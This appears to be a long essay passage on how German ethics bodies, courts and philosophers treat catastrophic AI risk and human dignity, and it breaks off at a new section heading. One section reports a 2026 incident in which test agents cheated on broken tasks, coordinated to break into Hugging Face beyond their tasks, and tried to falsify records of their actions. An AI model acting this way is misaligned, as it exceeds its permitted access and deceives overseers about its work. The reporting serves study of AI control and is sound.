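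The reviewers' most striking finding is that almost none of the papers discusses the conditions on which AI development depends, such as chips, data centres, investment, regulation and the power of the companies that own the systems. Thorstad, one of the exceptions, argues that physical limits and falling research productivity will slow the growth that many forecasts assume.

Bareis and colleagues turn these findings into a heuristic, a set of questions for anyone reading a warning about existential risk:

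- Does the argument infer general ability from games and benchmarks?
- Does it move from AI to general AI or superintelligence, and by what criteria?
- What would show that humans had lost control?
- Does it assume linear or exponential growth, or growth that depends on circumstances?
- Does it deal with ownership, infrastructure and regulation?
- Do the author or the author's employer gain from attention to AI?

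They conclude that the futures they reviewed are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. The phrase is D. C. Brock's, for problems it would be nice to have compared with the real agonies of the present. They argue that attention should move from the worst imaginable consequences to how AI is embedded in society now, since any future has to grow out of those conditions.

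The heuristic is useful, especially its question about ownership and infrastructure. Its questions would also work on a vendor's promise that software will end benefit fraud. But Bareis and colleagues designed the heuristic to pick out faulty alarms, so it doesn't cover the opposite claim, that developers will keep advanced AI under control. That claim also rests on assumptions, for example that the barriers around a system work as intended.

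### The limits of the review

The conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. Bareis and colleagues show that many published arguments for existential risk are poor, but a danger can be real even if most people who write about it argue badly. To call the danger itself implausible, they would have to show where the best arguments fail. Rejecting machine consciousness does not show this, because a system does not need to be conscious to pursue a goal that its operators would forbid.

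Their choice of databases made the best arguments hard to find. They expected indexed journals to guarantee a certain quality of argument but found bold, unsubstantiated claims in them. They admit that the databases miss some publications and that critics of the existential-risk literature seem to publish elsewhere. Many safety researchers also publish elsewhere, often in preprints and laboratory reports, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to look beyond conference proceedings to find this work.

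The search terms narrowed the field further. A paper on an experiment in which a model deceived its supervisors would appear in the results only if it also discussed catastrophe, extinction or "rogue" AI. Bareis and colleagues also excluded papers that mentioned existential risk only briefly. This is a reasonable way to study how academics talk about existential risk, but a poor way to learn what AI systems do.

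The review also doesn't report how many of the 81 papers make each mistake. "Many" could mean thirty or sixty, so a reader can't tell whether the appeal to consciousness is typical or just stands out. Finally, the review appeared sixteen months after the search, and the technology had changed a good deal in that time.

### Systemic risk as a bridge

In *Does the focus on the existential risks of AI detract from attention*, Orwat, Staab and Gazos (2026), from the same institute, suggest another way to relate the two concerns. They begin with the EU's AI Act, which counts loss of control, large cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons among systemic risks. They object that the law attributes these risks to individual providers or users. They focus instead on effects that many actors and AI systems produce together, such as discrimination that one system passes on to the next,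 growing dependence on dominant companies, and failures that spread along supply chains.

They think studying such processes can provide an analytical link to existential risk. They see a possible connection where safety, security or the environment is at stake, but leave open whether one exists for fundamental rights and democracy. They still want researchers to examine damage to rights and democracy as potentially catastrophic, since it may accumulate slowly until institutions fail.

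*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken political and economic structures past a critical threshold. On the accumulative account, disinformation or economic dependence could both cause harm now and contribute to a later catastrophe.

This is closer to a common analysis than anything in the 2026 review. But a link in principle still needs evidence of a mechanism. Many societies have lived with discrimination and monopolies for generations without collapsing, so researchers would need to show which AI harms reinforce one another and when the damage becomes irreversible. The abstract by Orwat and colleagues also doesn't settle whether worry about existential risk draws attention away from systemic risk. Settling that would require measuring how research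 money and political attention have shifted.

The project has since continued, and one strand, under Orwat, examines how generative AI can recognise, influence and control behaviour. ITAS's *Generative AI and changing human behavior* lists social scoring, targeted advertising and the design of AI agents among its subjects, and human dignity, discrimination and systemic risk among its concerns, but it does not list loss of control.

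### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep each one isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

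An error in the test made some of its tasks impossible. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and roughly 1,200 agents came to exchange messages through a shared software service. They divided up the work, and some risked their own results on experiments to gain information for the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

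The investigators had good access, with six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. But they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the activity. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The broad course of events is well supported. It is less certain why the agents under investigation acted as they did, because the evidence is largely their own written reasoning.

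The incident shows that agents can already form intermediate goals their developers did not give them, such as getting into another company's systems, and can cooperate to reach them. This answers one of the questions ITAS put to bidders in 2025 and now belongs under verified knowledge. It only partly supports instrumental convergence, since agents that risk failing their own tasks for the group do not fit a simple picture of self-preservation.

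The agents needed persistence, a badly made test and a shared service that their developers had not thought of as a means of communication. They did not need to be conscious or superior to humans in every field. Bareis and colleagues are therefore right that an AI system's surroundings deserve study. In this case, studying them makes the loss-of-control argument more plausible, because the weakness lay in the ordinary infrastructure around the agents.

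A temporary failure to contain agents makes the first steps of a human extinction scenario more credible but provides very little evidence about the last ones. These agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR reports no plan among them to harm people or seize political power. Activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the runs ended, and OpenAI could afterwards hand over the records for outsiders to examine. To end humanity, AI systems would have to withstand determined opposition for a long time and have the means to kill or permanently overpower people everywhere. The phrase "wishful worries" covers the whole scenario, but after July 2026 it no longer fits the first steps.

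The case also falls under both halves of the ITAS project. It involved a loss of control, Heil's subject, and arose from interactions among many agents, which the tender on systemic risk covered. A researcher who studied only single systems would have missed how the agents pooled their knowledge, and one who studied only interactions might not have asked whether developers could still correct the agents.

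According to The Decoder, an AI news site, METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. A TA office could then check its assumptions about control against actual cases and revise its judgement when an assumption proved wrong.

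## The German Ethics Council's 2023 opinion and its test of human authorship

In its 2023 opinion on AI, the German Ethics Council argues that only people can act and bear responsibility, and intention is central to that argument. The council therefore judges each use of AI by whether it strengthens or weakens human authorship, meaning people's ability to originate their actions and answer for them. METR's investigators, by contrast, could trace how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without settling whether the agents had intentions in any deep sense.

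Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, requested the opinion in October 2020. He wanted a multidisciplinary text on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines, a subject that leads more naturally to philosophy about human nature than to a study of what a powerful system might do. The council held a public hearing on current and foreseeable AI in February 2021 and published its opinion on 20 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT was released.

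Judith Simon and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin were the working group's spokespeople. Grunwald, the head of TAB, also sat on the council, so at least one member knew TAB's work on blackouts well. The full German text, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), runs to about 400 pages. The English summary, German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023), condenses the argument into 136 numbered paragraphs.

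### Narrow, broad and strong AI

The council distinguishes three kinds of AI:

- **Narrow AI** simulates human abilities in one domain or performs a specific task, such as interpreting X-rays.
- **Broad AI** works across domains. The council saw language models as moving in this direction and imagined later systems that combine language with other mental or physical skills, perhaps in a robot.
- **Strong AI** would go beyond even a perfect simulation of human thought and have mental states, insight and emotions.

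The difference between narrow and broad AI is one of degree, while strong AI would be a leap to something of another kind.

These categories mix ability with having a mind. A system that did every intellectual task better than any person but felt and understood nothing would count as very broad AI, not strong AI. AI safety researchers worry most about this kind of system, and the council has no separate name for it. The council also first explains "strong" AI as AI that equals or surpasses human ability, then a few paragraphs later makes mental states the criterion. A reader can easily mistake an argument against machine minds for an argument against machines that outperform people.

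### Why the council holds that software does not act

The argument runs as follows:

1. To act is to change the world purposefully, intentionally and under one's own control.
2. Software has no intentions, because it doesn't understand anything.
3. Software therefore does not act, however much it changes.
4. Only a being that can act can bear moral responsibility.
5. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who develop, commission and use the software.
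6. Whoever delegates a task to software must therefore consider whether this expands or diminishes people's authorship.

Most of the philosophical argument concerns the second step. The council relies on John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the "Chinese room". A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives numbered questions in Chinese through a slot. The person looks up each number in a table and passes back a prepared answer. The understanding belongs to whoever wrote the table, though people outside may think the person in the room understands Chinese. In the council's view, software likewise handles signs without understanding their meaning.

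The council adds that human reason is embodied. People learn to think by moving, feeling and dealing with others in a shared culture, so nobody can separate human reasoning from people's bodies and lives and write it down as rules. The council infers from this that machines cannot simulate thinking as such, and that AI development therefore has a limit.

The Deutscher Ethikrat writes that the systems it discusses lack genuine understanding, but a footnote records that members disagreed about whether this is true only of current and foreseeable systems or in principle. The council sounded more certain in public. In *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, Buyx (2023), the council's chair, addressed whether a strong machine intelligence equal to human intelligence could exist and whether future machines could act with full intention, and said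 the short answer was no. Nida-Rümelin added that people can neither hand their responsibility over to machines nor share it with them.

The council also has a practical reason for defining action narrowly. It wants to keep the number of supposed actors from growing as machines imitate people better, which helps in assigning blame. The council breaks responsibility down into who is responsible, for what, to whom, before which authority and under which norm. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the bank's staff might have to answer to the applicant for the refusal, before a court and under discrimination law. Under the council's definition, the algorithm cannot be the responsible party. But the definition is partly a choice about how to use the word "action", and engineers cannot use that choice to predict what a system will do.

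### The test in a welfare office

The council applies its test to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, all fields in which some people have much more power than others. In each field, it considers how much of a person's work the software replaces and whose options it expands or reduces. The answers may differ for officials, applicants and the public.

One case is software that estimates the danger to a child. It can expand a caseworker's authorship by giving her better evidence and correcting a mistaken hunch. However, its developers have already had to make a moral decision about whether it is worse to overlook a child in danger or to take a child from its family without good reason, because reducing one error tends to increase the other. The caseworker may not know that they made this decision.

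Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's result more than a person's, can also reduce her authorship. She still signs every decision, but if she accepts almost every recommendation, the software gradually takes over the decision-making. Families may then lose help because of an error or bias that nobody checked, as well as the conversation in which they and the caseworker would have worked out what they need. The council cites Austria's AMAS system, which predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work. Critics say it puts a restrictive budget policy ahead of the individual's need for help.

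The council makes nine recommendations for public administration. The more a decision affects someone's legal position, the more closely officials should look at the individual case, and people need effective rights to inspect and contest decisions. The most original idea is to reverse the duty to give reasons, so that officials would have to justify following the software's recommendation but would need no special justification for departing from it. The council wants this idea examined but does not endorse it outright. It would make automatic agreement more work, though an overstretched office might soon use one standard justification for every case.

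Better results alone can't justify a system, because German law also protects unconditional rights of the person, human dignity above all. At the press conference with Buyx, Simon gave the example of crime prediction software. Even if it calculates a 99% chance that someone will offend, nobody can rule out that this person belongs to the remaining 1%.

The council's worst case for public administration is a fully automated process in which technical systems make far-reaching and "potentially existential" decisions about people, and nobody can detect their errors any longer. "Existential" here means decisive for one person's life. The council also mentions a dystopian "algocracy", in which autonomous software rules over people. In both cases, people lose control without any machine resisting its operators, as officials keep their formal authority but slowly lose the ability to use it.

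### Dependence and misuse

In its final part, the council discusses ten topics that arose in all four fields:

1. How AI expands and diminishes people's options for action
2. Knowledge produced by AI, and the handling of its predictions
3. The risk to individuals when systems sort them into statistical groups
4. Effects on human skills
5. Privacy and autonomy, surveillance, and the caution people show when they feel watched
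6. Control over data, and the use of data for the common good
7. Critical infrastructure, dependence and resilience
8. Path dependency, secondary use and misuse
9. Bias and discrimination
10. Transparency, control and responsibility

Most of these are classic subjects of AI ethics. Topics 7 and 8 come closest to catastrophic risk.

The German Ethics Council observes that operators increasingly run power grids and similar systems over the internet, and that digital services have themselves become infrastructure. People rely on both, while AI makes them harder to understand and growing complexity makes society more vulnerable. The council recommends better protection for critical digital systems, compatible services that users can easily switch between, and alternative infrastructures, including independent public communication platforms. Under topic 4, it warns that a society that delegates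 too much may lose the skills it needs when technology fails.

Both everyday and large-scale harms justify this measure. With a second platform, users can switch if the first one manipulates what they see, and can keep communicating if it fails or comes under attack. The council cites both dependence on a few companies and vulnerability in a crisis. But its summary doesn't describe how a major failure would unfold or how many people it could harm, although TAB had studied both for a long blackout.

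Path dependency, which is close to Collingridge's dilemma, means that early decisions continue to shape a technology long after circumstances have changed. Once a technology is in use, people tend to find further purposes for it, some of them harmful. With a general method such as machine learning, it becomes hard even to say which uses are misuses. The council therefore wants development planning to address explicitly both long-term effects and dual use (beneficial and harmful applications), including effects that spread beyond one field.

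In principle this covers a model that helps chemists find medicines but could also help someone find poisons. The summary has no such example. Its example of an especially invasive technology is software for public decisions that citizens cannot avoid. The council names its earlier work on health data and care robots as forerunners of the opinion, but leaves out its 2014 opinion on biosecurity, which was mainly about misuse.

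The omission matters when the council suggests open source as a possible way to ensure and verify high standards of security and privacy. Open source suits welfare software, but the summary makes no exception for models that could help an attacker.

### Superintelligence in one sentence and a footnote

The Deutscher Ethikrat names the ideas at the centre of AI safety in its chapter on concepts. It notes that people have recently used the terms "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Super-Intelligence", above all in debates about transhumanism and the singularity, and says that these terms will play no role in the rest of the opinion. A footnote defines the singularity as a possible point at which AI surpasses human intelligence in every respect and could then develop itself further without control.

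The council gives no reason there for setting the subject aside. Its English summary mentions transhumanism and the "excessive fears" that AI sometimes arouses, but not superintelligence, the escape of AI systems from human control or a risk to humanity's survival. OPECST's rapporteurs at least argued, though badly, that the danger was improbable. The German council gave reasons for doubting that machines could have minds, which is a different question. Those reasons fall short of the standard set for the same-body test, which is a reasoned judgement about the danger.

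The timing partly explains this. The pause letter appeared on 22 March 2023, two days after the opinion, so neither the text nor the members' statements at its launch could respond to the letter. But the idea of losing control of advanced AI was not new in the German-speaking debate. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper for a foundation in the effective altruism movement, had argued that the largest dangers deserve serious attention even if they are unlikely, and it had separate sections on superintelligence and artificial consciousness.

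### Control without intentions

Even if the council is right that no machine has intentions, it doesn't follow that people can always control machines. The council doesn't draw that conclusion in its summary, but someone who heard Buyx's "no" might well do so.

A chess program shows why the conclusion fails. On the council's account, the program doesn't want to win, doesn't understand chess and doesn't act. It will still beat a grandmaster, because it reliably finds moves that lead to checkmate. The council describes reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, in similar terms. The algorithm adjusts its operations towards a goal and can follow a strategy that brings short-term setbacks but succeeds later. If developers specify the goal badly and give the system access to networks or machinery, it may find a route to the goal that they would have forbidden. Whether they can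 then stop it depends on what it can do and what they can still switch off, not on whether it is conscious.

The full opinion includes an example of large-scale harm without intention. German financial law limits independent bidding by algorithms, partly to prevent computers from setting off a financial crash. Several trading programs can cause a crash even if none of them has that goal.

The council's account of practical reason could support a better argument against the risk of catastrophe. It lists eight abilities that responsible action requires, including flexible use of rules, a quick grasp of complicated situations and the self-control to pursue a distant aim. If machines could not even imitate these abilities, they would be poor at the long and adaptable planning that a takeover would need. But this is a claim about performance, so researchers can test it, and Searle's argument about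 meaning cannot settle it. The council says it is fiercely disputed whether machines will be able to simulate these abilities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up their work and adapted to obstacles, so present systems can do some of this, at least for a while.

The council's view of responsibility is much more convincing. If AI agents cannot be held responsible for a break-in, the people who built and deployed them must be, and their company cannot use the agents' autonomy as an excuse. That rule is as useful after a catastrophe as after a wrongly refused benefit. The idea of authorship could also apply to catastrophes, since people who die in a disaster lose all their options at once.

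The test is harder to extend to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It begins with a task that somebody delegates, and nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack. For decisions that affect people deeply, the council wants a person at the end of the technical process who has both the power and the duty to decide. The agents did their damage before there was a result for such a person to approve. The council also says that AI must not reduce the effective options for controlling it. This could apply to agents, but somebody would first have to work out what effective control means for software that pursues a task for hours without supervision.

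### Children, chatbots and the council's next subjects

The council returned to digital technology in June 2026, again at the request of a Bundestag president. Julia Klöckner had asked it in October 2025 to consider the effects of social media on young people. Simon led the work on the reply, the German Ethics Council's *Protection, Participation and Empowerment of Children and Adolescents in the Digital World* (2026), which makes 13 recommendations.

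The council advises against blanket bans based on new legal age limits. The Deutscher Ethikrat newsletter *Infobrief* (2026) gives two of the reasons: young people often get round such limits, and much of their access to information, friends and creative work is now online. The council would rather oblige companies to make their services safer and give parents better tools. It does want to outlaw features that encourage excessive use, for adults as well as children. The council weighs protection against participation and empowerment, much as in 2023 it weighed the options people lose against those they gain.

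AI is a small part of this opinion. The council points out that a social media ban would not address the risks of AI chatbots, and it recommends that youth protection take more account of generative AI. It also recommends better protection against manipulation, for children and for the democratic process as a whole. The opinion thus raises harm to a whole society in the context of public communication, as the council did in 2023.

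Both requests concerned people's everyday dealings with technology. The council could take up loss of control over AI without a third request. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, it was working on opinions about long-term care and neurotechnology.

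## What human dignity implies for risks to many people at once

The German Ethics Council distrusts software that merely gets good results on average. Its strongest reason is human dignity, which no benefit to others can outweigh under German law. The council applied the principle to identifiable people, such as a jobseeker or a suspected offender. It is less clear what dignity requires when a policy carries a tiny chance of killing thousands of people, or everyone.

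### Persons and objects

Under Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, human dignity is inviolable and all state authority must respect and protect it. Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *75 Jahre Grundgesetz* (2024) adds that the "eternity guarantee" protects the article from constitutional amendments.

The philosophy behind the article is largely Immanuel Kant's. The University of Oldenburg's *Die Würde des Menschen in Zeiten multipler Krisen* explains that for Kant, dignity is beyond all price, and we begin to deny it when we accept people only as a means to an end. Kant's formula of humanity turns this into a rule never to treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. The word "merely" allows a patient to use a doctor as a means of getting well, because the doctor has agreed to this and can refuse.

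German judges apply the object formula, under which the state may not turn a person into a mere object. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) explains that officials may not treat people in a way that generally calls into question their status as conscious subjects or holders of rights. Judges must decide case by case whether an act does this. Everyone has equal dignity, whatever their health, achievements or remaining lifespan.

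### The hijacked aircraft

That judgment concerned the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. Germany passed the act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a scare in 2003, when an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked plane. The act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that somebody meant to use as a weapon against human lives. Six people who often flew challenged this power. The court declared it void, both because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in such an emergency and because the power violated human dignity.

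The court reasoned that passengers on a hijacked aircraft have already lost control of their lives to the hijackers. If the state then shoots the aircraft down, it kills them as a means of saving others and so treats them as objects too. The judges rejected several arguments for doing so:

- **The passengers accepted the risk by boarding.** The judges called this an "entirely preposterous fiction".
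- **They will die within minutes anyway.** A short remaining life has the same protection as a long one, and people on the ground can rarely be sure that nobody on board will survive.
- **They have become part of the weapon.** This argument treats people as things.
- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** It must, but only by means the constitution allows.

The judges did not think dignity ruled out shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only the attackers. Attackers are responsible for what they have set in motion and can stop it at any time.

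### Why dignity seems to leave catastrophe out

An official guided by this judgment might conclude that catastrophic risk has little to do with dignity. The court was protecting people trapped in a particular aircraft, whereas a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster has no victims yet and may never have any. The court also refused to weigh the passengers' lives against a larger number of lives on the ground, so the official could not justify an injustice to individuals simply by arguing that the disaster it prevents would kill more people.

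People who may never exist raise a further difficulty. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), on climate change, held that future generations do not yet have fundamental rights, either as a whole or as individuals. Extinction would violate the rights of everyone alive, but the official could not count the billions who would never be born. Killing every human being would then be only slightly worse than killing nearly everyone, even though the term "existential risk" is meant to distinguish the two.

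The argument about missing victims is weak. In the 2006 case, the Federal Constitutional Court heard six complainants who had not been on a hijacked aircraft, because they flew often enough that the law was likely to affect them. The ban on weighing lives against each other is also narrower than it looks. It stops the state from killing some people to save others, but a government with money for only one safety programme may still choose the one that prevents the larger accident. The argument about the unborn is harder to answer, because the answer requires a duty that does not depend on anyone's individual rights.

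### Protecting life and freedom in advance

Even in 2006 the court held that the state must not only refrain from killing but also protect every human life from unlawful attack by others, though it may usually choose how. The climate case extended this duty to a danger that builds up over decades.

The complainants, who included German children, people living on German islands and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, argued that the Climate Change Act of 2019 was too weak. The Act required greenhouse gas emissions to fall by at least 55% between 1990 and 2030. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the state's duty to protect life and health begins before any harm occurs. The duty can extend to future generations, although unborn people cannot claim it as a right. The judges also held that fundamental rights require protection from environmental damage "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic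 proportions", a phrase from a 2010 order.

The complainants nevertheless lost on this point. The court finds a breach only if the state takes no precautions, or if its measures are manifestly unsuitable, completely inadequate or far short of the goal. Germany passed this test because it had ratified the Paris Agreement and set targets. A government with an AI law and a few inspectors would probably pass too, even if its precautions were poor. The constitutional duty to protect life thus covers catastrophes but leaves legislators to decide how much protection is enough.

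The complainants living in Germany won on freedom instead. The court's argument had five steps:

1. To stop warming at a given temperature, the world can emit only a limited further amount of carbon dioxide.
2. Nobody can currently remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a large scale, so emissions are practically irreversible.
3. Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with future generations in mind. The state must therefore restrict emissions at some point.
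4. The more the country emits before 2030, the less time it has to develop alternatives and the harsher the later restrictions will be.
5. A lenient law today therefore already endangers the future freedom of people now alive.

The court gave legislators until the end of 2022 to set out what would happen after 2030. It didn't matter that the restrictions would affect practically everyone in Germany, since each complainant would still experience them personally. *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023), published on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, describes the result as a right to a proportional distribution of freedom over time. Koessler and Araújo (2021), in *A Novel German Precedent for Protecting Future Generations*, stress that Article 20a had been mostly symbolic until the judges ruled that courts could enforce it. They also think the decision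 could affect people living hundreds of years from now.

AI policy could use up future freedom in a similar way. A country that closes every office that can work without AI, or releases a system it cannot recall, leaves its future citizens fewer choices. But a court could not simply apply the climate decision to AI, because Article 20a covers nature and animals, and nobody can measure a society's remaining control over AI the way scientists can estimate the remaining carbon budget.

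Two of the court's principles would still be useful for AI. First, where the science is uncertain, legislators must take account of "sufficiently reliable indications" that serious or irreversible harm is possible. Second, a state cannot excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. Germany produces just under 2% of the world's greenhouse gases, but the court requires it to seek an international solution. By the same reasoning, a government whose country imports its most capable AI systems would have to negotiate with other countries about those systems' dangers.

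### Hans Jonas and the permanence of human life

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a kind of duty that the court's account of rights lacks. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) argued that earlier ethics dealt with people who lived at the same time and could affect one another. Earlier ethics also took humanity's continued existence for granted, but modern technology can destroy the conditions of human life.

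Jonas did not think Kant's main test, whether you could want everyone to act on your principle without contradicting yourself, could show that ending humanity is wrong. He observed that there is no contradiction in the thought that humanity will end, or in a present generation securing its happiness in a way that prevents later ones from existing. He therefore added a separate imperative, addressed to governments more than to individuals, that nothing they do may have consequences that rule out "the permanence of genuine human life".

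According to *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021), Jonas thought we owe this duty to the "Idea of Man" rather than to future individuals. Humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility. If they died out, responsibility would disappear from the world, so being able to take responsibility obliges us to make sure that there will be others who can bear it. Jonas's model is the newborn child, whose mere breathing obliges the people around it to take care of it.

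Extinction is then wrong for a reason beyond the number of people it kills, and that reason doesn't require giving rights to the unborn. But *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that the argument depends on an intuition about newborns that some people may not share. Jonas conceded that someone could break the imperative without contradicting herself and that its foundation must be metaphysical. An ethics council whose members hold different faiths or none could hardly adopt that foundation, though its members might accept the duty for their own reasons.

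Jonas developed these ideas in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), where he gave predictions of disaster priority over predictions of success. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, cites the book's strictest rule, that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or essence of humanity as a whole. Jonas had given the reason for this rule in 1972, when he argued that people can now do more than they can foresee, so not knowing the final consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

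The rule sets no minimum probability. People can imagine a path to extinction from almost any technology, and often from doing without it, for example if a banned AI system would have stopped a pandemic. Nordmann's complaint about incredible futures applies here. The court's requirement of sufficiently reliable indications would make the rule usable. A government would then have to act on a threat to humanity even if its probability was low, but only once there was real evidence for it.

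### Losing control as an injury to dignity

A catastrophe can injure people's dignity without killing them. *The principle of human dignity*, from DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, explains that dignity protects people's ability to set their own purposes and everything they need to use that ability, including the natural, economic and social foundations of their lives. If a population could no longer correct or switch off the AI systems that ran its economy, it would lose some of those foundations even if everyone stayed alive and well fed.

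The 2006 judgment supports this reading, since the judges described the passengers as people who could no longer determine their own circumstances. Jonas made a similar point about drugs for schoolchildren and electrodes in the brain. He wrote that we take something away from the dignity of the person whenever we substitute an impersonal mechanism for the human way of dealing with human problems.

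Human dignity is the most promising link between AI harms and catastrophic AI risk. A jobseeker who can't contest her automated score suffers the same kind of injury, on a smaller scale, as a society that can't contest what its AI systems do. An ethics council could use the concept of dignity to examine both, as the same-analysis test requires.

One difficulty is that a violation of dignity needs somebody to commit it, and under the German council's account of human authorship, software cannot act. The wrong would therefore lie with those who built or deployed the system, or with a state that failed to protect its people. Another difficulty is that people depend on many things they do not control, such as currency markets, and no one calls this a breach of dignity. So dependence violates dignity only when people lose every effective means of challenging and changing what governs them.

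### A fairer ambulance service

Suppose a government wants to replace its local ambulance control rooms with one national AI system. Dispatchers send help more slowly to callers with foreign accents, and the new system would spare 20,000 people a year this treatment. But a single fault could stop ambulances across the country. Engineers estimate that the change would add a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people.

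Someone who only added up outcomes would multiply 10,000 deaths by 1/100,000 and get 0.1 expected deaths a year. She would approve the system at once, especially since people also die when ambulances are slow.

The system is also compatible with human dignity. Unlike in the aircraft case, the government isn't choosing anyone to die, and no one's death would help anyone else. Dignity is also a reason against the old arrangement, since a dispatcher who makes callers wait longer because of their accents denies their equal worth. People who care about dignity therefore cannot automatically prioritize preventing either the disaster or the discrimination.

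Human dignity does forbid some ways of running the system. The government could not test it only in poor districts on the ground that lives there matter less. It also could not prepare an emergency plan for doctors to take ventilators from patients who still needed them in order to save more people elsewhere. Taking the ventilators would come very close to shooting down the aircraft. The duty to protect life also forbids introducing the system with no precautions against a national failure.

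Between these limits, dignity does not settle how much extra risk is acceptable. Under the proportionality test, German courts ask whether a measure that restricts rights is suitable, whether a milder one would work equally well, and whether the burden is reasonable for those affected. The second question is the most useful here. The government could keep the local control rooms staffed and let the AI check their decisions for bias. If this removed nearly all the discrimination, the national system would be hard to justify. The staff could also hear complaints on ordinary days and take over if the AI failed, so this measure would protect people from both kinds of harm.

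If the local rooms removed only half the discrimination, the government would need another rule to decide whether 10,000 people a year should keep waiting longer to make a remote accident less likely. Jonas's rule does not settle this, because 10,000 deaths would not endanger humanity as a whole. The rule would apply only if there were good evidence that the system could cause human extinction, and it would then forbid the system no matter how many people the system treated more fairly.

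Bublitz and Winter's *In Dubio Pro Futura* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) proposes that when the law leaves a court with several equally acceptable answers, the court should choose the one most favourable to humanity's long-term interests. They compare this with the rule that criminal courts must decide factual doubts in the defendant's favour. The proposal is meant for risks such as extreme climate change, pandemics and unaligned AI. It doesn't require rights for future people, and nobody loses a legal claim, since it applies only where the law allows more than one answer.

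This rule would help only a little in the case of the ambulance service, because it is for judges and the choice belongs to legislators. It is also uncertain which option would serve humanity's long-term interests, as a state that treats its citizens fairly may be better prepared for later crises. Bublitz and Winter suggest that judges could take advice from a new council specialising in catastrophic and existential risks. Because its mandate would be narrower than the German Ethics Council's, the new council would be less likely to overlook superintelligence but would have little reason to consider callers with foreign accents.

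### The number of future lives

Longtermists would approach the ambulance case differently. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines longtermism as the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the long-run future go well. One well-known argument for it relies on multiplying a change in the risk of extinction by the number of people who could live in the future. A critique from global dis:connect, a German research centre, quotes a version by Nick Bostrom in which cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 100 billion times as much as a billion lives.

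The claim holds only if the expected number of future lives is about 10⁴⁰, because a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻²⁰ and 100 billion times a billion is 10²⁰. With numbers this large, even a tiny effect on the risk of extinction outweighs every benefit to people now alive. No amount of fairness could justify the ambulance system if it raised that risk by 10⁻²⁰. But if fairer public services made a country slightly more stable and lowered the risk by the same amount, they would become more urgent than almost anything else. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so the decision would rest on a guess.

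For larger and better-supported dangers, longtermists and defenders of dignity can agree on what to do. Maas (2022) writes in *Paths Untaken* that a longtermist view of law might favour delaying or restraining advanced AI if it were as dangerous as some suggest. Jonas would restrain it because nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, and a constitutional lawyer would do so because the state must protect people already alive. All three could support a law against releasing a system that its developers cannot switch off.

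They would disagree about other policies, such as building a shelter that could keep a few thousand people alive through a catastrophe that killed everyone else. A longtermist might consider it among the best things a government could buy, because the survivors could have countless descendants. Jonas would value it too, because human life would go on. A lawyer concerned with the right to life would find it less attractive, because the same money might protect far more of the people alive now. Jonas and the longtermists disagree on other matters. Jonas's imperative does not call for a larger population, and by his standard a future of contented people under machines they could never overrule would hardly count as genuine human life. A longtermist who valued only well-being might consider that future a great success.

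Longtermism and human dignity conflict most sharply over killing. A longtermist who considered only the expected number of lives saved would shoot down an aircraft full of innocent people if this made extinction even slightly less likely. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court forbade killing the passengers to save people on the ground, and uncertainty about what was happening on board strengthened its objection. But the court expressly left open whether people might be obliged to sacrifice their lives for the community if that were the only way to stop an attack aimed at destroying society.

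## The German Data Ethics Commission's five-level scale of risk

Human dignity rules out some uses of software, but governments must still decide how strictly to supervise the rest. The Data Ethics Commission (2019), a temporary body advising the German federal government, proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels by the harm they could do, with stricter rules at each higher level. The proposal came more than three years before the German Ethics Council's opinion on AI.

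### A commission with one year to report

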